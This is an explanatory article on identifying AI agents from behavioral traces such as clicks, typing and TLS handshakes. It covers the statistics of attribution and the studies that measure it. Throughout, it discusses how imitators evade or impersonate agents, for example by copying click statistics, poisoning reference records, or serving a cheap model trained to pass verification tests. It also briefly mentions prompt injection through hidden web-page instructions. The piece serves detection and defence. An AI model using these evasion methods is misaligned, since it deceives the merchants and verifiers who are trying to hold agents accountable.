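# Behavioral fingerprinting of AI agents and its limits against deliberate impersonation

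## What identifying an agent by its behavior means

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by browsing websites, filling in forms or editing files. Whatever an agent does leaves a trace with somebody, such as a list of clicks and their times, a run of network packets or the wording of a message. Behavioral fingerprinting is the attempt to work out which agent produced such a trace. Researchers use the term "attribution" for identifying the source. They usually run several agents themselves, label each trace with the agent that produced it, and use the traces to train a classifier, a program that assigns each new trace to one of those agents.

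Suppose an online shop discovers that forty orders from the past week were paid for with stolen cards. The logs show a visitor that clicked near the center of each button, paused for about the same time before each click, and left delivery notes in the same courteous phrasing. A well-known shopping agent behaves the same way, and the shop has records of thousands of its ordinary visits to compare. The shop needs to determine whether that agent placed the orders.

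### Model, harness, product, person

The shop could be asking about the model, the language model that decides each next step, or about the harness, the software that feeds the model its observations and carries out its actions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's harness as the part that assembles what the model reads, offers it tools, applies permissions, and handles feedback and stopping. The shop could also mean the product, a harness bundled with one or more models that a company sells under a name, or the person who gave the agent its task.

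Identifying the model behind an agent may not identify the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty widely used agent products as of the end of 2025, and nearly all of them ran on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. So if the shop establishes that a Claude model was behind the orders, many products could still have placed them. Identifying the product may not identify the model either, because nine of the thirty let the customer choose among model providers.

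Wang and colleagues call a trace a joint product of the model and its execution environment, and how much each contributes varies between agents. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) contrasts coding agents such as Agentless, whose fixed procedure determines most of what happens, with open-ended agents, in which the model picks the actions. Researchers therefore have to decide what their labels stand for. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) run fourteen models through the same harness and try to identify the model. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) label traces by product or framework instead, so three of their six agents have different labels even though they run on the same model. A method that scores well on one of these tasks may not score well on the other.

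An agent's behavior doesn't identify the person using it, and the same agent shops for honest customers and for thieves. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* lists three things merchants want to know: whether the agent is approved, whether it represents a known customer, and what instructions that customer gave. Clicks and pauses help answer the first question but hardly help with the other two. This is a serious gap for the shop because, when there is fraud, the person who gave the agent its task presumably committed it.

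### Who is watching, and what they can see

As a website owner, the shop is fairly well placed to observe an agent. Kang and colleagues built a test site that shows how much an owner can log: the internet address and time of each request, the settings that a visitor's software proposes when it opens an encrypted connection (the TLS handshake), and the headers, which are lines in each request that describe the visitor's software. A small script in the page also records clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movement, with times to the millisecond. Lugoloobi and colleagues use only what the script records, partly because a visitor can forge headers. The owner also sees anything the agent types into a form, but not the task, the model's reasoning, or what the agent did on other sites.

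A network observer, such as an internet provider, can see the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets but cannot read their contents. What it can learn depends heavily on which connection it observes, because traffic between a user and a hosted agent differs from traffic between that agent and the shop.

An API customer wants to know whether the seller delivered the advertised model, unlike the shop, which wants to identify an uninvited visitor. An API is an interface through which programs send queries to a model, and the customer pays for the answers. In the usual case, as *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) describes it, the customer sends text and gets text back, but can't see the model's parameters and often can't see the hidden instructions that the service adds. A developer who runs the harness locally also sees every tool request, file change and test result, but still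 can't see which model the remote service used.

The model owner has the parameters and the server logs, and can watermark the output before sending it. If the suspect agent runs on the owner's servers, the owner may be able to answer the shop's question by searching the logs for the forty orders. This works only for models that run nowhere else, because anyone can run a copy of a model with published weights where the owner can't observe it.

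An incident investigator arrives afterwards and depends on the records other people kept. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that investigators should have activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools it used. They note that incident reports based on public data leave out details such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that manipulated input may exist only before or during a run and be gone by the time anyone investigates.

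Suppose a legitimate agent placed the orders after reading hidden instructions on a malicious web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The shop could use a behavioral fingerprint to identify the right product, but it would need a record of what the agent had read to determine who was at fault.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and signatures

Li and colleagues use "fingerprint" for an identifier that comes from characteristics a model already has. A watermark, by contrast, is a statistical pattern that someone deliberately plants in text or actions and that a person with the secret key can check for. With a cryptographic signature, the agent's operator attaches to each request a code that only the holder of a private key could have computed. The receiver verifies it with the matching public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains for merchants. Watermarks need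 the cooperation of whoever controls the model's output, and signatures need the agent operator's. Fingerprints need nobody's cooperation, which explains much of their appeal but also their weakness as proof. Wang and colleagues treat a match as behavioral evidence for or against a claim about a model, not as authentication.

At the end of 2025, the shop would rarely have had a better way to identify an agent than by its behavior. Of the thirty products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six sent browser identification resembling ordinary Chrome's and connected from home or local internet addresses, so their visits blended in with human traffic.

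An observer can collect fingerprints passively, by recording what an agent does anyway, or actively, by giving it something to respond to. The tracking script of Lugoloobi and colleagues is passive. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) propose an active method. A service replaces the usual CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, with multiple-choice questions that have no correct answer. It then compares the visitor's choices with the known preferences of candidate models. Active testing lets the observer pick the most revealing situation, but the other side may notice. Li and colleagues warn that a service's safety filters can catch suspicious test queries and spoil the responses. The shop can actively test future visitors, but it has only logs for the forty orders placed last week.

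### Evasion and impersonation

So far the discussion has assumed that the visitor behaved naturally. But fraudsters who know that the shop keeps behavioral records have a reason to alter the traces they leave. Evasion means changing a trace so that observers don't recognize its true source. Impersonation, which some authors call spoofing or forgery, means changing it so that observers attribute it to a particular other source.

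Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, write the difference down for text. Let *S* be the model that wrote a text, *T* the model that the forger wants to frame, and *e*(*x̂*) the label that a classifier *e* gives to the altered text *x̂*. Then:

- evasion succeeds when *e*(*x̂*) ≠ *S*
- impersonation succeeds when *e*(*x̂*) = *T*

The target success rate is the share of attempts that meet the condition *e*(*x̂*) = *T*. Since *T* and *S* are different models, every successful impersonation is also a successful evasion, but an evasion can succeed without impersonating *T*. In one example from the paper, a GPT model wrote a summary, a rewriter tried to make it look like Gemini's work, and the classifier assigned the result to Grok, so the evasion succeeded but the impersonation failed. With four candidate models, if rewriting removed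 all trace of *S* and the classifier picked one of the other three at random, every attempt would evade but only a third would hit the target.

An evader succeeds if the shop files the orders under "unknown", but an impersonator must make the shop confidently misidentify who placed them.

One motive for impersonation is to pass off a cheap model as a costly one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models where official access is expensive or unavailable. Customers can't directly verify which model answers, so a seller could serve a cheaper one and keep the difference. Imitating the costly model becomes worthwhile only once customers run tests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) considers a provider that charges for a strong model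 but serves a weak one that it has trained to respond to the tests as the strong one would.

Another motive for impersonation is access. According to the security company HUMAN Security, site operators often let well-known AI crawlers through because they expect visibility or traffic in return, so using one of those names can get other software in. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) describes hostile scanners that used such names while searching web servers for keys and passwords. Impersonation can also give access to a pricing plan. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports on coding tools that presented themselves as Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, to run on flat-rate subscriptions. Both reports describe false declarations of identity, which are easy to make. Copying another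 agent's behavior takes more work and is worthwhile mainly where somebody checks behavior.

The third motive, and the one that should worry the shop, is to put the blame on someone else. The best-documented precedents involve people. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) separates impersonation from obfuscation in human writing, much as Yuan and colleagues do for models, and describes a forensic case in which Jamie wrote messages in Debbie's name. Some recipients believed them for a time, but linguists could tell the two writers apart, partly by how each used the semicolon. For AI agents, this motive is so far mostly inferred from cases like that one, though a scanner that identifies itself as ClaudeBot already leaves Anthropic's name in its victim's logs, whatever its operator intended.

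### Measures of accuracy

Before the shop accuses anyone, it needs to know how often its classifier is wrong, and "accuracy" can mean several different numbers. In an example with invented figures, the shop tests the classifier on 100 traces from each of three agents, including the suspect, A.

| True source | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 100 |
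| B | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 96 | 84 | 300 |

Recall is the share of an agent's own traces that the classifier identifies correctly. For agent A, that is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Precision is the share of traces assigned to an agent that really came from it. For A, that is 90 out of 120, or 0.75. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.82 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.76 for C. Macro F1 is the plain average of the three agents' F1 scores, 0.80, and it gives a rarely seen agent as much weight as a common one. Random guessing would score about 0.33 among three equally common agents and about 0.07 among fourteen.

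The false positive rate is the share of traces from other sources that the classifier wrongly assigns to the agent. For A it is 30 out of 200, or 0.15. For an accusation, this rate deserves more attention than macro F1, because precision changes with the mix of visitors and the table assumes equal numbers of each. Suppose A accounts for only 100 of the shop's 10,000 agent visits and the classifier's error rates stay the same. It then finds 90 of A's visits but wrongly attributes 1,485 other visits to A, so precision drops from 0.75 to about 0.06.

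A shop is harmed if it mistakes a malicious bot for a customer's authorized agent, or the reverse. Visa's *Security and Trust* says that blocking a malicious bot protects the merchant's business, while blocking an authorized agent loses a sale.

The table also assumes a closed set, meaning that the true source is one of the candidates. A closed-set classifier has to pick A, B or C even when a new agent D made the visit. In an open set, the source may be an agent that nobody has recorded before, so the classifier needs an "unknown" option. Lugoloobi and colleagues test this by leaving one agent out of the training data and checking whether its traces stand out from those of the training agents.

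Their measure for that test is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The classifier scores each trace by how familiar it looks, and AUROC is the probability that a random trace from a known agent scores higher than a random trace from an unknown agent, with ties counting half. For example, if two known traces score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the known trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

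All of these figures come from traces whose sources weren't trying to look like anyone else. The 0.15 in the example is how often B and C resemble A by accident. If the fraudster set out to resemble A, the shop needs the target success rate, which can't be worked out from the table.

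## What statistics says about telling agents apart and imitating them

The shop's problem belongs to hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics for deciding which of two sources produced some data. Suppose agent A, the suspect, leaves trace *x* with probability *P*(*x*), and another agent, B, leaves it with probability *Q*(*x*). Nobody knows the distributions *P* and *Q* for real agents, so a classifier works from sample traces. But mathematicians can prove how well the best classifier could do if it knew both distributions, and no real classifier can do better.

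### The likelihood ratio

Suppose A clicks near the center of a button 75% of the time and B does so 60% of the time (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of an observation *x* is *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*), which is 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25 for a central click and 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625 for an off-center click. If the shop first considers A and B equally likely, one central click moves the odds to 1.25 to 1 in favor of A.

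A classifier makes the best use of a trace by computing this ratio and naming A when the ratio is above some threshold. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) proves this result, known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Any other rule that makes fewer false accusations than the threshold rule must miss more of A's own traces.

How well even this rule works depends on how much the two agents overlap. The usual measure is the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)| over all possible traces. It is 0 if the agents behave identically and 1 if they never leave the same trace. For any classifier,

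true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

where the true positive rate is the same thing as recall. To see why, take the possible traces one at a time. If the classifier names A for trace *x*, it is wrong whenever B left it, which adds *Q*(*x*) to the errors. If it names B, it adds *P*(*x*). The best it can do is accept the smaller of the two each time, and those smaller numbers add up to 1 − TV.

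For a single click, TV is 0.15. The rule that attributes every central click to A has a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.60, so it reaches the limit exactly but is still nearly useless. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a classifier reliable enough to support a serious accusation, catching 90% of the guilty with a false positive rate of 1%, needs a TV of at least 0.89.

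### How evidence adds up over many events

Fortunately for the shop, a visit contains many clicks. If events are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. When A really is the source, the average amount that each event adds is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)]

With natural logarithms, *D* is measured in nats. For the clicks, *D* is 0.75 × ln 1.25 + 0.25 × ln 0.625, or about 0.05 nats per click. To go from even odds to odds of 1,000 to 1, the shop needs ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which takes about 138 clicks.

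Now suppose B's operator tries to imitate A by raising B's share of central clicks from 60% to 70.5%, which closes 70% of the gap. *D* drops to about 0.005, and the shop needs about 1,380 clicks for the same odds, ten times as many as before. The increase is this large because, for small gaps, *D* shrinks roughly with the square of the gap.

Stein's lemma turns *D* into an error rate. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove in *Information Theory* that, for independent events, if the classifier may miss a fixed share of A's traces, its lowest achievable false positive rate falls roughly as exp(−*nD*), where *n* is the number of events. This is only an approximation for short traces, although TU Berlin's online textbook *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* says it tells practitioners exactly how many samples they need. With 138 clicks and *D* = 0.05, exp(−*nD*) is one in 1,000. A rule that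 attributes a visit to A when at least 94 of the 138 clicks are central catches about 97% of A's visits but misattributes about 3% of B's. Raising the threshold to 104 cuts the false positives to about one in 10,000 but misses half of A's visits.

The imitator does much better against these rules than B did. With 70.5% central clicks, it passes the 94-click threshold about three times in four. With only 138 clicks, no threshold the shop could choose gets the true positive rate more than about 0.45 above the false positive rate.

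Real events aren't independent, so their separate divergences can't simply be added up. If an agent pauses for two seconds before one click, it probably pauses about as long before the next, so the second pause adds little evidence. By the chain rule for KL divergence, each event contributes only the divergence that remains after accounting for all earlier events. A long, repetitive trace may therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent events. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showing that a detector needs more samples when the samples depend more on each other.

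Dependence between events can also help the observer. Suppose A alternates between scrolling and clicking, while B repeatedly scrolls twice and then clicks twice. Both agents scroll half the time, so the divergence between their event frequencies is zero, but an observer who looks at the order of events can tell them apart almost at once.

### What a match is worth when some visitors are imitators

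Odds of 1,000 to 1 reflect only the evidence from the trace. The shop also has to consider how likely A was before anyone looked at the trace, and which alternatives to A are realistic.

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.02 (these figures are also invented). If A produces 10% of all agent traces and nobody is imitating it, 10,000 traces will yield 750 correct matches to A and 180 wrong ones, so 81% of matches are correct.

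But the shop is investigating fraud, and the mix of agents behind harmful acts may be quite different, because an agent doing nothing wrong has little reason to pose as another. Suppose that A is behind 5% of harmful acts, other agents behaving naturally are behind 75%, and imitators of A, which succeed 60% of the time, are behind 20%.

| True source | Harmful acts out of 10,000 | Chance of a match to A | Matches to A |
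|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.75 | 375 |
| Other agents | 7,500 | 0.02 | 150 |
| Imitators of A | 2,000 | 0.60 | 1,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,725 |

The same classifier is now right in 375 of its 1,725 matches, or about 22%. Making it better at telling ordinary agents apart would hardly help, because even a false positive rate of zero would raise that figure to only 24%. Cutting the imitators' success rate from 60% to 10% would raise it to 52%. The shop therefore needs to know both the target success rate and roughly how many imitators there are, and laboratory tests of a classifier can't provide the second number.

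### Whether imitation must win

Sadasivan and colleagues make the best-known case that it must. Their subject is telling AI text from human text, but they point out that their theorem holds for any two distributions, including a person's writing and the output of a model that an adversary has trained to mimic that person. Since the true positive rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, they add up this limit over all false positive rates and obtain

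AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a total variation distance of 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC of about 0.6, not much above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An adversary who can keep lowering this distance will eventually defeat every detector. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes that detection is possible only until models approximate human writing closely enough.

The theorem is sound, but Sadasivan and colleagues offer weaker evidence for the empirical claim that TV falls towards zero. They trained small networks of increasing size on artificial three-token sequences, where they could compute TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. For real text, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web pages and again saw TV fall. To make that calculation feasible, though, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Two texts can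 match closely at that level and still differ in their words. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, so if the shop's classifier can't tell B from A, the agents may be nearly identical or the classifier may be poor.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that it covers only a single sample, whereas an observer can often collect many, such as the posts from a Twitter account. If the TV per sample is δ > 0, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, and the number of samples needed is on the order of 1/δ². In their experiments on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

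They also report that giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain seems too large, because if the scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise AUROC only to about 0.81. The way the pairs were put together may account for part of the difference.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) reconciles the two results: one describes the effect of bringing the distributions closer together, and the other describes how much an observer can learn from the remaining gap. Which matters more depends on the size of that gap and the number of events observed. To stay hidden over *n* independent events, an imitator has to shrink the gap per event faster than 1/√*n*. If each of the shop's forty orders took thirty clicks, the shop has 1,200 clicks to analyze. That is well over the 138 needed to distinguish A from the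 original B, but slightly under the 1,380 needed to distinguish A from the imitator.

However, the shop may not be justified in pooling all those clicks. Posts on Twitter are linked by the account that made them, but forty orders on forty stolen cards may come from one visitor or several. Pooling the orders assumes they came from the same visitor, which is part of what the shop is trying to find out. Pooling also requires A to stay the same while the shop collects evidence, but *Who Wrote This?* points out that companies update and replace their models.

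### The parrot argument

A different objection to the idea that imitation must succeed comes from network security. Tor is a network that hides which websites its users visit, and some governments block it. Several research groups built tools that disguise Tor traffic as something a censor would be reluctant to block, such as Skype calls. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) tested three of these tools and found that even a weak censor, such as the operator of a single Wi-Fi access point, could pick out their traffic.

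SkypeMorph and StegoTorus both copied the sizes and timing of Skype's packets well enough to pass tests based on those statistics, but neither copied the separate control connection that accompanies every real Skype call. Houmansadr and colleagues considered improved versions with a fake control connection and showed that a censor could still expose them by dropping a few packets. Skype responds to such losses in a genuine call with a burst of activity on the control connection, but the fake connection would not react. StegoTorus also posed as a web server, but it reported success when asked for a page that didn't exist, where a real server returns an error.

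From cases like these they list what an imitator must get right: side connections, the links between connections, responses to errors and bad network conditions, typical user habits, and the bugs of one particular version of the software. The censor needs to find only a few discrepancies. They add that partial imitation is worse than none, because the disguised traffic was easier to recognize than plain Tor.

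In a likelihood ratio, a single discrepancy can outweigh a thousand good matches. If A never does something and the visitor does it, *P*(*x*) is zero, so the ratio is zero and A is ruled out, whatever the rest of the trace looks like. At the shop, an imitator might copy A's clicks and pauses but respond to a rejected postcode in a way A never does, which would show that the visitor was not A.

This argument is weaker for AI agents than for Skype. The tools in the study were hand-built copies of software that responds to a given fault almost the same way every time. A language model's behavior varies from run to run, so an unexpected response is usually evidence of imitation rather than proof. An imitator that learns from recorded traces may also pick up quirks that nobody thought to list. Researchers have proved separate limits for imitators fine-tuned to pass as another model.

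Houmansadr and colleagues advise designers to run the real program, with the hidden traffic inside it, instead of mimicking it. Kadianakis (2013) reached the same conclusion in a reply on a Tor mailing list and suggested using an actual browser and web server. A fraudster can also follow this advice by signing up for agent A and giving it the stolen cards. The behavior would then match A's perfectly, because A placed the orders.

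### Why it matters which features the observer measures

Classifiers use features that someone has chosen, such as average pause length or the share of central clicks, rather than the whole trace. By the data-processing inequality, the TV or KL divergence between two agents cannot be larger when measured on these features than on the full traces. No later analysis of the features can recover differences that they leave out.

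Polyanskiy and Wu use the inequality to derive a lower bound on the divergence any test needs. For a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the total divergence must be at least 3.8 nats. At 0.05 nats per independent click, the shop needs at least 77 clicks, and at 0.005 it needs at least 765. These minimums apply only to clicks. If the shop also recorded scrolling, and the imitator hadn't copied A's scrolling, the shop might need far fewer events.

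Looking at only a short stretch of a trace at a time also makes agents harder to tell apart. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers an observer who examines *k* tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time in a text of *n* tokens. If the divergence between the two sources over the whole text is *D*, this observer's advantage over guessing is at most √(*kD*/2*n*). For the 138 clicks, with a total divergence of 6.9 and one click examined at a time, the limit is about 0.16.

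Whether an imitator succeeds therefore depends on which features the observer measures. An observer who records only click positions cannot tell A from an imitator that matches those positions perfectly, but the imitator's typing may still differ from A's. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem applies to whichever features the observer measures. If TV is small for those features, the shop can gather more events or measure something else.

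### Who moves last

In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) model impersonation as a game. An attacker alters the output of source Y to pass as source X, but can change it only by a limited amount. A defender tries to tell the difference using only how often each symbol occurs. Barni and Tondi prove that the critical amount of change, which they call the "security margin", is the smallest average change per symbol that would turn Y's frequencies into X's. If the attacker's limit is below this margin, the defender can push both kinds of error towards zero by collecting longer sequences.

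In the click example, B has to move 15 clicks in every 100 to match A's frequencies. The imitator that reached 70.5% moved only 10.5, so the shop can still catch it with enough data. If B moves all 15, the shop can't tell it from A with any number of clicks, as long as the shop only counts them. An agent probably can move that many, since shifting a click a few pixels barely affects its task. But if it also copied A's choice of products, the thief might not get the goods he wanted.

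The defender's best test in this game is the same whatever the attacker does, so the defender loses nothing by moving first. The test accepts a sequence as X's when its frequencies are close enough to X's in KL divergence. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) show that an attacker who can alter the output of both sources also has an attack that, for long sequences, is optimal whatever the defender does.

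Both results assume memoryless sources, in which each symbol is independent of the ones before it. The defender in Barni and Tondi's game can also use only one kind of statistic. In practice the observer can change what it measures, so it matters a great deal who moves last. When the shop decides on the spot whether to admit a visitor, the imitator has the advantage, because it can learn which visits were turned away and adjust. The shop moves last in the case of the forty orders, because the traces are already in its logs. It can check them for any features it recorded, including ones the thief never thought about.

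The shop has to be careful with this advantage, because if it tries 100 new features that each flag 1% of A's genuine visits as odd, a genuine visit will look odd on one of them on average. It should check any discrepancy it finds against new visits that it knows came from A.

The shop also has to trust its records of A. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) studies an attacker who can add fake samples to the data the defender uses to learn what X looks like, or replace some of the real ones. The shop's records of A come from thousands of visits it took to be A's. If an imitator made some of those visits, the records already include the imitator's habits.

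## Experiments on instrumented websites: clicks, typing and pauses

A website owner can test how recognizable agents are by sending them to a page that records every click, key press and scroll. Three groups have done this: Lugoloobi and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*. Their classifiers don't all identify the same thing.

| | Lugoloobi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
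|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier names | Model | Product | Product or framework |
| Agents | 14 models in one harness | 7 products | 6, of which 3 share a model |
| Visits per agent | 1,050 | About 1,000 | 30 |
| People for comparison | None | 56 students | 30 volunteers |
| Score from behavior alone | Macro F1 of 0.73 to 0.79 | F1 of 0.999 | Accuracy of 100% |

Products look much easier to recognize than models because each product has its own code for clicking and typing. Fourteen models in one harness all use the same code, so they can differ only in their decisions and speed.

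### Naming the model inside one harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues used Midscene.js, a harness that shows the model a screenshot and carries out whatever click or key press the model chooses. Each model tried to answer 600 questions from Wikipedia and find 450 products on Amazon, with two sets of tasks on each site. The researchers computed 41 numbers from each visit, such as the average time between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled, and the share of its clicks that landed on links. They trained several classifiers on each task set. The best was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

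The paper's headline figure of "up to 96% F1" is the score for a single model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia sets. Over all 14 models, macro F1 was 0.79 and 0.75 on the Wikipedia sets and 0.74 and 0.73 on the Amazon sets. Random guessing would score about 0.07. On WebShop, the larger Amazon set, F1 was 0.93 for Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.69 for GPT-5.4, 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.45 for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

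A model's ability doesn't explain how recognizable it is. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions in one Wikipedia set correctly and was identified with an F1 of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialized in operating screens, answered under 3% correctly but was identified with an F1 of 0.90. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and F1 was close to zero.

Macro F1 was about 0.97 with only two candidate models and fell steadily as the researchers added more. Scores would likely be lower than these for a shop with more than 14 models among its visitors.

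These results also give a rough false positive rate. If the classifier identifies about three-quarters of traces correctly and all 14 models are equally common, it wrongly attributes, on average, about 2% of the other models' traces to any given model. The earlier invented example used these same rates, and only 22% of its matches were correct because of imitators.

Reaching this accuracy takes a fairly long visit. Averaged over the four task sets, macro F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete visits. A shop that blocks agents on arrival therefore has to accept many more errors than one that examines its logs afterwards.

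### Habits that give a product away

Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and reply to a forum post. They tested five commercial agents on it: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus. They also tested two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, and asked students to do the same tasks on their own computers.

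The agents differed most clearly in how they filled in text fields:

- ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.
- Atlas and Comet also pasted, but usually by triggering a paste event directly, without the keyboard.
- Manus typed each letter, holding the key for about 53 milliseconds and leaving just over one millisecond before the next.
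- Browser Use held each key for about 10 milliseconds and left about 5 between keys.
- Skyvern inserted most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters.
- Claude normally changed the field's contents without pressing any keys.

Scrolling also distinguished the agents. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to the part of the page they needed, which suggests that they read the page's code. Claude, Comet and Atlas scrolled in short bursts, which fits an agent that takes a new screenshot after each one. Mouse movement was useful only for telling agents from people, because all seven agents jumped directly from one click to the next.

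XGBoost identified the seven agents and the students with an F1 of 0.999 from 50 measurements of this kind. Using only 418 other features that described the browser and computer, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, it reached an F1 of only about 0.8. On a Mac, for instance, Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical browser fingerprints, so the classifier labeled all three as Atlas.

Kang and colleagues designed pages to bring out differences between agents. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, another had a quiz whose answer buttons carried misleading labels in the page's code, and a third showed its confirmation only after a few seconds. Three of the agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source frameworks running on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The others were the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each running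 on its maker's own model.

The behavioral classifier identified every trace correctly. Three of the frameworks share a model, so it must have told them apart by their harnesses. The other three agents differed in both model and harness, so the experiment can't show which one the classifier detected.

Perfect accuracy in this test doesn't rule out a substantial number of false matches in practice, because each agent made only 30 visits. For each agent, the test included 180 traces from other agents and from people, and the classifier attributed none of them to that agent. But a classifier with a true false positive rate of 1.7% would still make no errors on 180 such traces about one time in twenty. At the shop with 10,000 agent visits, 100 of them from A, that rate would produce about 170 false matches to A.

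The test pages may also have made the agents easier to tell apart, because the classifier's features included which pages an agent had visited and which tasks it had completed. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button, and the other four skipped the page with the delayed confirmation in all 30 visits. An ordinary online shop doesn't have such test pages, and its visitors don't all follow the same instructions.

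The two studies of products also disagree about Skyvern. Wang and colleagues recorded it typing the ends of long texts key by key and found a rule for this in its source code, but Kang and colleagues saw no key presses when it entered text. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different versions or settings. Either way, a shop that relied on an old record of Skyvern's typing could fail to recognize it.

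### Handshakes and headers

Before an agent can click anything, its browser has to connect to the site. The browser starts the TLS handshake by sending an unencrypted message called the ClientHello, which lists the encryption methods and options it supports. Different browsers and programming libraries send different lists. JA3, a widely used TLS fingerprint, condenses the list into a short code that a site can compare with codes it has seen before. Chrome now shuffles part of the list, so JA3's successor, JA4, sorts that part before computing the code.

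A TLS fingerprint identifies the software that made the connection, and many agents use the same software. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared six web agents with people and older tools, and found only 21 different TLS fingerprints (JA4 codes). Claude for Chrome, which runs in the user's own browser, had the same codes as a person using Chrome on the same computer. ChatGPT Agent, which runs on remote servers, had a code that no other tool shared.

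In the study by Kang and colleagues, TLS features alone gave an F1 of 0.74, and the headers sent with each request gave 0.79. Neither classifier ever identified Gemini correctly, because the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT agents had almost identical connections. Some of the differences the classifiers found may come from the computers the agents ran on. Browser Use and Skyvern preferred a different encryption method from the other four agents, but Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, chooses its preferred method partly based on the computer's processor, so the same agent might switch groups on another machine.

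A few connection features were more distinctive. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent a combination of headers that no real browser would produce. About 13% of Skyvern's connections seemed to come from a second program alongside its browser. Houmansadr and colleagues detected imitations of Skype because they lacked a side connection, and an imitator of Skyvern who copied only the browser could make the same mistake.

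Connection features can still be copied. The sender chooses the text of its headers, and Kang and colleagues cite a software library, uTLS, that can reproduce another program's ClientHello. But they consider TLS the hardest layer for an adversary to change, because doing so means modifying the browser's own networking code. Their argument concerns an agent posing as a person. An agent posing as another agent that uses the same version of Chrome may not have to change its handshake.

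Connection features are faster, though. With all layers combined, macro F1 passed 0.6 after three requests, before the page had recorded much behavior.

### How far a fingerprint carries

The high scores so far come from classifiers tested on the same site, tasks and harness that they had trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues changed these one at a time:

| What changed between training and testing | Macro F1 | Chance |
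|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.07 |
| The set of tasks, on the same site | 0.41 to 0.56 | 0.07 |
| The website | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The harness, with six models | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.17 |

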